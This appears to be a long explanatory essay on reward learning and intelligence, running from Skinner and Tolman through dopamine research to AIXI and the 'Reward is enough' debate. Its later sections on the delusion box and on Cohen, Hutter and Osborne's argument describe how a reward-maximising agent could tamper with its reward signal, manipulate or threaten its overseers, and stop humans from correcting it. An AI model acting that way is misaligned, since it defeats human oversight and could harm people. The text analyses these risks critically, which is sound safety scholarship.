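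B. F. Skinner put rats in a box with a bar on one wall. When a rat pressed the bar, a food pellet dropped into a tray, and the rat soon pressed more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer. If pellets came only after a light flashed, the rat learned to press only then. Skinner trained animals to do complex things by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour he wanted, a method he called shaping. A neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies food can also become a reinforcer, much as cell B in the corridor gains value because it leads to C. Skinner thought that money and approval become reinforcers for people in this way.

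He believed that the same principles would explain human behaviour, including speech. If so, a scientist who knew a person's current surroundings and history of reinforcement could predict what the person would say, with hardly any theory of what went on inside the person.

### Ten days without food

The best-known evidence against the behaviourists comes from a 1930 experiment in which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a difficult maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and one found it only from day 11 onward. Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* that if learning required reinforcement, the rats that never found food should not have improved at all, and those fed from day 11 should have begun to improve only after that day, at about the pace of the always-fed rats in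 their first few days.

Carroll, in *Psych in Real Life*, gives the average number of wrong turns, which are approximate figures from a teaching version of the results:

| Day | Always fed | Fed from day 11 | Never fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 11 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

The late-fed rats first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so it could not affect their errors until day 12. After that single meal, they ran the maze as well as rats that had found food there every day. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the layout all along but had lacked a reason to use it. He called this latent learning and said the rats had formed a cognitive map.

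The corridor learner from the first section could not have done this. After ten walks without reward, all its values would still be 0, and the first reward would raise only the value of the last cell. The Monte Carlo method would do no better, because it would give credit to the whole day-11 route, including its sixteen wrong turns. An agent with a world model could do it easily. It would record which door leads where, and once food appeared it could work out the shortest route. Such an agent would still count as an RL system in Sutton and Barto's broad sense, even though it would learn the layout without any help from reward.

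The experiment is less decisive than many textbooks suggest. Even the never-fed rats cut their errors from 30 to 16, so perhaps something other than food, such as getting out of the maze, was rewarding them. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to the common claims that such experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement and that no behavioural theory can explain the results. He also thinks textbooks accept the cognitive map too easily. In a later experiment by Tolman and two colleagues, rats whose usual path was blocked most often chose a new alley that led towards the food. Kim, in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, reports that several later studies failed to reproduce this result.

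*Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) describes Tolman's early work as an attempt to fix problems within behaviourism, although his wording made it easy for later cognitive psychologists to claim him as a forerunner.

Some behaviourists replied that rats have an exploratory drive, which the maze satisfies before any food arrives. They may well be right, but if a theorist can add a new drive whenever an animal learns something without an obvious reward, no experiment could ever show that learning happens without reward.

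### What counts as a reinforcer?

The linguist Noam Chomsky made this kind of complaint about Skinner's account of language. His 1959 paper, *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, argued that the main terms of Skinner's 1957 book have a clear meaning in the bar-pressing experiments but lose it when Skinner applies them to speech. The theory covers almost nothing that people say if we read the terms literally, and reading them loosely enough to cover everything reduces it to ordinary talk about wants and beliefs in a different vocabulary.

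Chomsky began with the term "stimulus". Skinner held that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky pointed out that the person might equally have said "Tilted", "Hanging too low" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner would then have to say that some other property of the picture controlled the response. But we can identify that property only after hearing the remark, so the theory can't predict the remark.

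Reinforcement has a similar problem. Skinner defined a reinforcing stimulus as one that strengthens a response, so the law that reinforcement strengthens responses is true by definition. This matters little in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows that the reinforcer is a pellet and can study what happens when pellets come more or less often. Outside the laboratory, someone has to identify the reinforcers independently. Skinner wrote that a child who imitates aeroplanes reinforces himself automatically, and that a writer can be reinforced by readers centuries later. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had come to mean that X wants Y, likes Y or wishes that Y were so. On that reading, the claim that all speech depends on reinforcement has too little content to be refuted.

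Chomsky also gave evidence against a more definite theory, that all learning depends on reducing a drive such as hunger. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was thirty seconds of looking out of a window. Some songbirds learn features of their song before they can sing it. A young child of immigrants may pick up a second language perfectly from other children in the street, while the parents never master its finer points, though they are highly motivated and keep practising. This last example is the most telling for language because it suggests that differences between learners can matter more than how much they want to learn.

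These examples don't all count against Skinner. As Chomsky noted, Skinner rejected the drive-reduction theory, so they count more directly against theorists like Hull. Skinner also presented *Verbal Behavior* as an interpretation of everyday facts, not as an experimental study, so it would be unfair to expect a finished predictive theory from it. But his interpretation could not support his claim that the speaker contributes very little.

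The charge of emptiness applies to the claim that people acquire language through reward, unless someone says which events are rewarding and how they could teach grammar. It doesn't carry over directly to RL programs, because their designers write down the reward before learning starts and anyone can then check whether the program learns from it. Critics later accused the paper "Reward is enough" of repeating behaviourism.

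Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that RL itself took over behaviourism's exclusion of internal structure. This fairly describes a learner that only adjusts its responses, but not RL systems that learn a model and plan with it. Even the corridor learner keeps predictions of future reward, which is more internal structure than a strict behaviourist would have accepted.

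### The missing juice

Tolman's theory also gave expectations a central place, and Ormrod describes an experiment by Elliott that shows why. Rats that had run a maze for bran mash, which they loved, began to find sunflower seeds there instead. They slowed down until they were slower than rats that had found sunflower seeds all along. Both groups were now getting the same food, so the food alone can't explain the difference. The rats used to bran mash were getting less than they expected.

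In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that the brain signals differences of this kind. Schultz had recorded from neurons in monkeys' midbrains while the monkeys received drops of fruit juice, sometimes after a light or a sound. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and movement, in many parts of the brain. Dayan and Montague saw that the recordings resembled the bracketed quantity in the temporal-difference rule, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which neuroscientists call the reward prediction error.

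The trained corridor learner shows how the match works. Its values for cells A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with γ = 0.9. Its arrival in A stands for the cue, and the reward at the exit stands for the juice. Since the cue comes without warning, the moment before it has a value of about 0.

| Condition | What the dopamine neurons did | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice without a cue | Fired a burst at the juice | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
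| Cue, then juice, after training | Fired a burst at the cue and did not react to the juice | Cue: 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0 = 0.73. Juice: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Cue, but no juice | Fired a burst at the cue, then fell below their usual rate when the juice was due | Cue: 0.73. Missing juice: 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

When the expected juice fails to arrive, nothing happens to the monkey, so no outside stimulus can explain why the neurons fall silent at that moment. The brain must have some prediction of when the juice should arrive. The theory also explains why the response moves from the juice to the cue. Once the monkey has learned that the cue predicts juice, it expects the juice, and only the cue is a surprise.

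Recordings alone can't show that the signal causes learning, so in 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats. Animals normally learn little about a new cue when an older cue already predicts the reward. The researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, which created an artificial prediction error, and the rats then did learn about the new cue. In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found that, as mice learned, a dopamine response moved gradually back in time from the reward towards the cue, much as value spreads back through the corridor.

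### Does the brain look forwards or backwards?

Also in 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued in *Science* that neuroscientists had the wrong algorithm for how animals learn. In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns what usually follows a cue. Jeong and Namboodiri's group proposed that the animal instead looks back from an important event, such as a reward, and learns what usually came before it. On their account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and its activity only sometimes resembles a prediction error. For example, dopamine responses to unpredictable drops of sugar water grew as mice received more of them, although the drops were no more surprising than before.

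Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, give the formula that connects the two directions:

P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The term on the left, the forward prediction, is the chance that a reward follows the cue. P(cue ← reward), the retrospective share, is the share of rewards that the cue preceded. Suppose a tone sounds ten times an hour and a reward comes once an hour, always after a tone. The retrospective share is 1 and the ratio of rewards to tones is 1/10, so each tone has a 10% chance of bringing a reward. If the rewards stop, the forward prediction falls to 0, but the retrospective share stays at 1 because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives. This would explain why an animal whose response to a cue has died out often recovers it within a few trials.

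The theory also implies that giving the animal rewards that the cue did not precede can erase the memory. Jeong and colleagues taught mice that two tones, A and B, each brought sugar water half the time. When they then played only A, without reward, the mice stopped licking at A but quickly started again once the rewards returned. Other mice heard unrewarded A trials mixed with rewarded B trials. These mice relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. The result held even when the rewarded B trials came days after the mice had stopped responding to A. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons at the time of B's rewards, the memory of A survived.

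In a related study, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) varied the time between trials. Mice that heard a tone and got sugar water about once a minute needed 94 trials on average to start licking at the tone, while mice that waited ten minutes between trials needed 8.8. Both groups therefore learned in roughly an hour and a half of training, though the spaced group got a tenth of the rewards. The spaced group's dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials. Standard temporal-difference models treat the step size α as a free setting, so one can make it ten times larger for the spaced mice, but the learning rule doesn't explain why it should be larger.

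Defenders of prediction errors can answer at least part of this. Qian and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards, some without warning and some after a different cue. Only the rewards that came without warning weakened the response to the original cue. The retrospective model did not predict this difference. A temporal-difference model did, provided it had a suitable representation of the time between trials, and neural networks trained with the temporal-difference rule developed such a representation on their own.

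That last result matters because a defender who can choose the representation after seeing the data can explain almost anything. Chomsky made the same complaint about Skinner's stimuli. Jeong and colleagues report that a network model of this kind fails on their memory-erasure experiment. But their study is still a preprint, and the same San Francisco laboratory produced all three studies that challenge the standard theory, so replication by another laboratory would strengthen the evidence considerably.

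The outcome may matter less to the question of whether people learn by reward than it does to neuroscientists. If Jeong and colleagues are right, the brain doesn't use the corridor rule, but reward still triggers learning and dopamine is still involved. Loosemore's word "irrelevance" is too strong under either theory.

### Habit and planning in the same person

But learning which cues precede sugar water is very different from solving an equation. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed the two-step task to test whether people simply repeat actions that were rewarded or plan using a model of the situation.

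The player first chooses between two options, which we can call left and right. Left leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and to a green one 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. On either screen, the player chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning on each screen change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose a player chooses left, happens to land on green, and wins. A player who acts from habit will tend to choose left again because it was followed by money, but one who plans will see that right is more likely to lead back to green. If green now seems to pay 70% of the time and blue 40%, left is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49, and right is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61.

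Daw and colleagues found that people used both habit and planning. Brain scans also showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which receives a lot of dopamine, reflected predictions from the planner's model as well as from habit. The balance between the two is uncertain, because a habit learner with a clever enough description of its situation can imitate planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that people relied almost entirely on planning when given clearer instructions, so some of the apparent habit may have come from players who misunderstood the game.

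This is evidence against the idea that human choice is only the strengthening of successful responses. It is compatible with RL in the broad sense, but a player who plans needs to know that left usually leads to blue, and winning or losing doesn't teach that. As with Tolman's rats, reward gives the player a reason to use the model but doesn't supply its contents.

### Where the rewards come from

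Skinner decided when to reward his rats, but nobody decides how much reward a child should get at each moment. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has a theory that part of the brain does this. In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. Byrnes thinks it starts life with no useful knowledge and has to learn everything. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for things like hunger, pain and social feelings, and it supplies the rewards.

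Roughly, the cortex builds a world model by learning to predict the next sensory input. It also produces thoughts and plans, such as going to the kitchen for a sandwich. Other parts of the Learning Subsystem predict how the Steering Subsystem would react to the plan, and the Steering Subsystem rates the plan using these predictions and direct information such as blood sugar level. Highly rated plans tend to continue, and dopamine helps correct the predictions when they are wrong. In this picture, most knowledge comes from prediction, while reward shapes which thoughts a person pursues and what the person wants.

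Byrnes separates the two parts mainly because genes can't easily refer to learned ideas. No gene can specify which cells in a particular person's cortex will come to stand for "my friend is angry with me". Innate circuits therefore need crude detectors of their own. The brainstem has a simple visual system, which may be why newborns turn towards faces before they have learned much about them.

His claim that the cortex starts without knowledge is much easier to dispute. It allows for elaborate inborn wiring and an inborn learning method, but it conflicts with the view Chomsky later developed, that children are born knowing what human grammars can be like. The division into two parts doesn't depend on that claim, because even a cortex with some inborn knowledge would need something to signal what matters.

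Byrnes reaches a very different conclusion about friendliness from Loosemore's. If an AI worked like a brain, its builders would have to write the Steering Subsystem themselves, and nobody knows how the human one produces compassion. An AI that could learn like a human but had carelessly chosen rewards could be very capable and not care about people at all.

Brains are therefore good evidence that reward learning can be part of a general intelligence, but much weaker evidence that it could produce one by itself. Humans learn from reward, but they also have a cortex shaped by evolution and grow up among people who talk. Mice have dopamine neurons that behave much like those of monkeys, yet no amount of reward will teach a mouse calculus. This is true even of mice that live among people, which counts against the reply that people learn more because their surroundings reward far more abilities.

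## AIXI: intelligence defined as maximising reward

Animals' brains do much besides learn from reward, so it is hard to tell from animals how far reward alone could take a learner. In 2000 Marcus Hutter avoided this problem by defining an imaginary agent, AIXI, whose only aim is to collect as much reward as possible in any world that a computer could simulate. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. AIXI is the closest thing to a mathematical statement of the view that reward is enough, and researchers have also used it to make some of the most precise arguments that a reward maximiser would be dangerous.

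### The formula

AIXI lives for m time steps. At step k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the agent's whole rule for choosing its next action in one line, which we can write as:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left:

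1. Each q is a program that could be running the world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The programs run on a reference machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far, together with the future it is considering.
2. Each program gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so every extra bit halves its weight.
3. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life.
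4. The alternating Σ and max signs look ahead. AIXI averages over what the world might do at each step and assumes that it will make the best choice itself.
5. The arg max picks the action with the highest weighted total.

Suppose AIXI has two buttons and three presses left, and only two programs fit its history. In a 3-bit program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In a 4-bit program, the rewards are swapped. AIXI's plan takes into account what it will learn from the first press. If it starts with left, it will get 3 under the 3-bit program. Under the 4-bit program it will get nothing on the first press, switch, and get 2. The weighted total is 1/8 × 3 + 1/16 × 2 = 0.5. Starting with right gives 1/8 × 2 + 1/16 × 3 = 0.4375, so AIXI presses left.

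AIXI learns by discarding programs that turn out to be wrong, and it can do this after any observation, with or without a reward. It would therefore learn the layout of Tolman's maze even if the maze contained no food.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. AIXI would keep both rules but give the longer one less weight.

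### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to turn their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number that any agent could in theory receive:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is μ's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1.

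Legg and Hutter chose reward as a way to tell an agent its goal. A built-in goal would limit each agent to one task, and explaining the goal in words would require an agent that already understood language. Reward also works for simpler creatures, such as dogs trained with treats.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and two agents:

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight on the first machine | Weight on a second machine |
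|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

On the first machine, A scores 1/4 + 0 + 1/32 = 0.281 and B scores 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/64 = 0.266, so A is more intelligent. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On the second machine, environment 1 takes 3 bits and environment 2 takes 2. B then scores 0.328 and A scores 0.156, so B is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

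Legg and Hutter knew that complexity depends on the machine, but thought the choice of machine mattered little. A program that translates between two machines has a fixed length, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity, and they expected this number to be small for reasonable machines. That is true, but each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, and a single bit is enough to reverse the ranking in the table.

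### Bad priors

AIXI's prior is the set of weights it gives to possible worlds before it has seen anything. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some choices of reference machine can give AIXI a disastrous prior.

For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a large weight to one particular world. This world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but the first time the agent does anything else, it enters what they call hell, where the reward is zero forever. In one version, this world has ten times the weight of all the others combined. On a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome, trying the right button is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI will keep pressing left as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

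AIXI will also never discover its mistake, because the peculiar world and the ordinary one look identical to an agent that only presses left. In a game of predicting bits, such a prior could keep AIXI on a policy that gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half right.

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that when a predictor of a computable sequence uses a poor reference machine, it makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because data keep arriving and correct it. But an agent's data depend on its actions, so a prior that discourages an action can also prevent the agent from getting the evidence that would correct the prior.

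Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI gets the highest possible Υ if AIXI and Υ use the same universal Turing machine, but that an AIXI built on another machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If Υ is defined with a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum.

An older result in AIXI's favour was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, because whenever a rival policy acts differently, some computable environment rewards the original policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's forever. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", since its merits depend on the universal Turing machine used to define it.

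These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of "natural". Requiring that programs for an ordinary machine run on the chosen one with only a few extra bits would not exclude the machine in the hell example, which needs at most 4. Extra exploration would overcome the bad prior, but the agent might then have to try things that it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous.

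*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports measuring intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The bad priors strengthen this objection, because what counts as "simplest" depends on the choice of machine. They show that the formula doesn't determine which machines are sensible, but not that AIXI would be stupid on a sensible one.

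### What AIXI shows, and what it doesn't

AIXI is a good argument that maximising reward suffices for intelligence in principle, given a sensible prior and unlimited computation. If planning, language or deceit would earn more reward, AIXI has a reason to use them, and nobody has to program them in separately. Hutter lists many such abilities, including reasoning, creativity and association. He says that planning is built in, that most of the others have to emerge, and that most of his claims about them still lack proofs.

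This result is to be expected, because Υ counts only reward and AIXI maximises expected reward across the same weighted environments. In the first section's terms, AIXI supports a claim about the RL problem but provides very little evidence about RL methods. Its formula has no update rule like the one in the corridor example, and it finds good actions by considering every program and every possible future. Loosemore could fairly object that this extra machinery produces all of the intelligence and that reward is only one bracketed term in the formula.

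Nobody can build AIXI, because it is uncomputable. A computer could approximate its choices ever more closely but could never be sure it had finished. Hutter therefore calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a similar difficulty makes Υ hard to turn into a practical test.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) also describes a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. It needs time on the order of t × 2ˡ. If l is 100 bits, about the size of a dozen typed characters, 2ˡ is more than 10³⁰. This exponential growth resembles the explosion in Loosemore's ladder, but it comes from searching through all short programs, which practical learners don't do.

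A cruder approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, did run. It combined a data compression method with a search method that had worked well in computer Go, and it learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman without being given the rules. Hutter thought this answered the criticism that his work was only a theory. It was an achievement, but the agent couldn't consider every program, so it lacked much of what makes AIXI powerful. Hutter also said it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error. A few years later, DeepMind's Atari player learned dozens of them, using a neural network that drew little on AIXI.

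AIXI also starts out knowing nothing about our world, and Hutter expects that a robot with an AIXI brain would run out of battery unless a teacher looked after it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by such an agent, since systems that start with knowledge about Earth do much better here. AIXI would outperform them in unfamiliar worlds unlike ours.

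### Intelligence when resources are short

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues that by assuming unlimited computation, AIXI leaves out what a theory of intelligence should explain. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system has fixed computing power and must respond in real time, including to problems nobody prepared it for. AIXI meets half of the definition because it lacks knowledge, but it never runs short of time or memory.

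The two definitions differ most clearly on a lookup table. Leike and Hutter point out that a table storing AIXI's first few thousand actions can score very close to AIXI, provided that later rewards count for little. The Legg-Hutter measure would therefore rate the table as extremely intelligent, while Wang's definition would not count it as intelligent at all, because it doesn't adapt and fails once its stored actions run out. Most people would agree with Wang here, although the table can't be built any more than AIXI can, because filling it in would require the same impossible computation.

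Hutter has a reasonable answer to the complaint that unlimited computing power makes intelligence trivial. He says such power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough for a computer to solve. AIXI is meant to provide that precise statement. On this view, Wang is describing the engineering that remains once we know what to approximate.

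But most of the intelligence may be in the engineering. Perfect chess is easy to define, but the definition explains almost nothing about how a grandmaster chooses a move in two minutes. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) denies that any single number measures intelligence, treats skill at achieving goals as only one aspect of it, and calls AIXItl physically infeasible. He argues that a mind with limited resources needs several kinds of learning that help one another when they get stuck, which he calls cognitive synergy. But he also thinks it is worth approximating the ideal agents with practical systems that pursue reward step by step. Limited resources are therefore a strong reason to expect that any real mind needs more than reward, but they don't rule out a role for reward.

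### The delusion box

AIXI is designed to maximise reward, which raises the question of what it would do if it could get reward by cheating. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, rewarded partly for the state of its battery and body and partly by human teachers. He guesses that it would probably not take drugs (hack its reward system), because it would die and lose its future reward. He also says it might manipulate or threaten its teachers, and leaves open whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or murderous.

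The argument about drugs depends on hacking being fatal. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered agents like AIXI that have access to a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent change its own inputs in any way. If the agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work and 1 for using the box, then with 1,000 steps left it would gain by spending fewer than 400 of them getting the box to work. The agent's model of the world could correctly represent the box's inputs as false, but its formula for choosing actions gives this no weight.

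Ring and Orseau compared several kinds of agent. A goal-seeking agent that judges success by its observations also uses the box, because the box lets it observe success. An agent that seeks correct predictions uses the box to make its inputs easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use it, because it learns nothing from inputs it has created itself. The problem therefore extends beyond reward to many goals that depend on the agent's inputs.

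A deluded AI would not necessarily be harmless. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose own code is part of the world and can be damaged. They concluded that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Once the box is running, the agent can lose reward only if something damages it or switches off the box.

### The message and what it refers to

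*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) turns this into an argument about agents we might deploy. Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is whatever number the camera reads. We want the agent to learn the first, but no observation can refute the second. An agent that considers the second plausible has a reason to hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

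The argument rests on six assumptions, which in plain terms are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its world, so it will think of the one about the camera.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis we wanted.
4. An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart costs little, whichever is true.
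5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, it can probably find some way to interfere with its reward, unless there is a theoretical reason why this is impossible.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including us, if winning is possible at all.

Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If the camera hypothesis is true, using the card adds 0.4 reward per step, or 400 in all. If the box hypothesis is true, suppose that trying the card wastes one step and loses 0.6 reward. Trying the card is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%. When the agent tries it, it receives a reward of 1, because the reward does come through the camera.

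The agent then has to keep people from taking the card away. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. The agent could always use more energy to make its reward slightly more secure and, according to the University of Oxford's summary, would leave us none for things like growing food.

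Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares trying to stop such an agent to playing Go against AlphaGo. It also notes that the fifth assumption fails for a system with only a few possible actions, though internet access would give it many more.

The third assumption looks like the weakest. If an agent starts only with Occam's razor, the reference machine determines which hypothesis is simpler, so the theory gives no reason to expect an even balance. A system that had first learned from human writing might begin with a very strong expectation that people who give a reward mean something by it. But in the example, the bias would have to be roughly 670 to 1, and a longer life would raise that figure.

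Such a bias would closely resemble Leike and Hutter's hell. If the agent were convinced that touching the camera led to zero reward forever, it would never touch the camera and never find out that it was wrong. The kind of prior that makes AIXI act stupidly elsewhere could therefore stop it from cheating here. But the designer would have to define "touching the camera" broadly enough to cover every trick a cleverer agent could think of.

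The whole list also depends on the premise that the agent plans over a long period to maximise a goal it infers from its rewards. This is true of AIXI, but whether real systems trained by reward come to want reward is a separate question.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and their concerns about each. One is myopia, in which the agent maximises only near-term reward. If the agent in the example considered only the next step's reward, it would try the card only if it gave the camera hypothesis a probability above 60%. But it would be useless for work whose rewards come late. Another remedy is imitation learning, in which the agent copies what people do instead of looking for the actions with the highest reward.

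Cohen went further in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, which assigns a probability to each assumption and argues that the risk of such a catastrophe exceeds 35%. If the six assumptions were independent, each would need a probability of about 84% to reach that figure, even if someone were certain to build an agent of this kind. A probability of 84% seems high for the third assumption.

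### Goals other than reward

If the reward channel causes the trouble, one response is to give AIXI a different goal but keep its way of learning and planning. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work out the mathematics of replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of actions and observations. They do this partly for safety, since they think AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it received.

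The replacement works for any continuous utility function, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change total utility only slightly. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step would always give slightly more utility.

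A less obvious problem is that some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing output. The usual interpretation is that the agent has died. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that we could also interpret it as ignorance, because the program has stopped making predictions. In their example, an agent chooses between two buttons. The safe one gives a reward of 1 every time. The risky one gives 2, but each press has a one-half chance of ending the program's output before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t), so always pressing the safe button is worth 1 in total.

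If silence means death, the risky button is worth 2/3, and the agent should play safe. If silence means ignorance, a pessimistic agent assumes the worst possible rewards from then on, which in this world are 1 per step. The risky button is then worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and the agent should press it. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same rewards would choose differently because their designers interpreted silence differently. Wyeth and Hutter don't think there are strong arguments for equating silence with death, but they admit that pessimism also needs a justification.

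Their generalisation shows that AIXI's reward can be replaced with another goal without changing how it learns and plans. In this framework, Bensinger is right against Loosemore by construction, because the formula represents an agent's goal separately from its understanding of the world. We can't tell from the formula whether the two would be so separate in minds that people can build. A new utility function also doesn't solve the problem of the delusion box by itself. If the function depends only on the agent's observations, an agent that can fake those observations will still have a reason to do so.

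## The 2021 paper “Reward is enough” and its critics

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all worked at DeepMind, argued in *Reward is Enough* that one reward in one complicated world could be enough to produce general intelligence. AIXI has unlimited time to think and has to cope with every world that a computer could simulate. The agents in the paper have limited memory and live in a single world that keeps changing while they think, so a lion may attack while an agent is still deciding whether to run.

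### Two claims under one title

"Reward is enough" proposes that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent acting in an environment. Seeing, remembering and talking would all help the agent gain reward. The hypothesis concerns what these abilities are for and leaves open where they come from.

Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful enough RL agent, learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment, would in practice become generally intelligent. If the conjecture is true, they write, it offers "a complete pathway" to building artificial general intelligence.

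A person can accept the hypothesis but reject the conjecture. For example, someone might think that all of a squirrel's abilities help it get food, but that most of them evolved and no squirrel could learn them in one lifetime.

Both claims differ from the reward hypothesis, which holds that reward can express any goal. "Reward is enough" also claims that language would appear even if the reward had nothing to do with language. This goes further than saying that rewarding a behaviour can train it, as when a designer rewards an agent for every grammatical sentence. In the paper's most extreme example, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools and set up a company.

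The pebble example is very close to the paperclip maximiser from the first section. Silver and colleagues use it to argue that designers don't need a carefully chosen reward to get intelligence. But if almost any reward will do, Bensinger's point against Loosemore applies too. "Reward is enough" also notes that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal" to the goal.

### From clean kitchens to language

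The paper also describes a kitchen robot whose only reward is a cleanliness score, which could come from occasional human inspection. To get a high score, the robot would have to tell clean forks from dirty ones and remember where things are. It would also have to predict messes by following conversations, and encourage small children to make less mess.

The paper then discusses several abilities that researchers usually study separately. They often study perception as the labelling of photographs, with every mistake counting the same. For an animal, the harm from mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming. An agent that maximises reward has a reason to look more carefully when a mistake would greatly reduce its reward.

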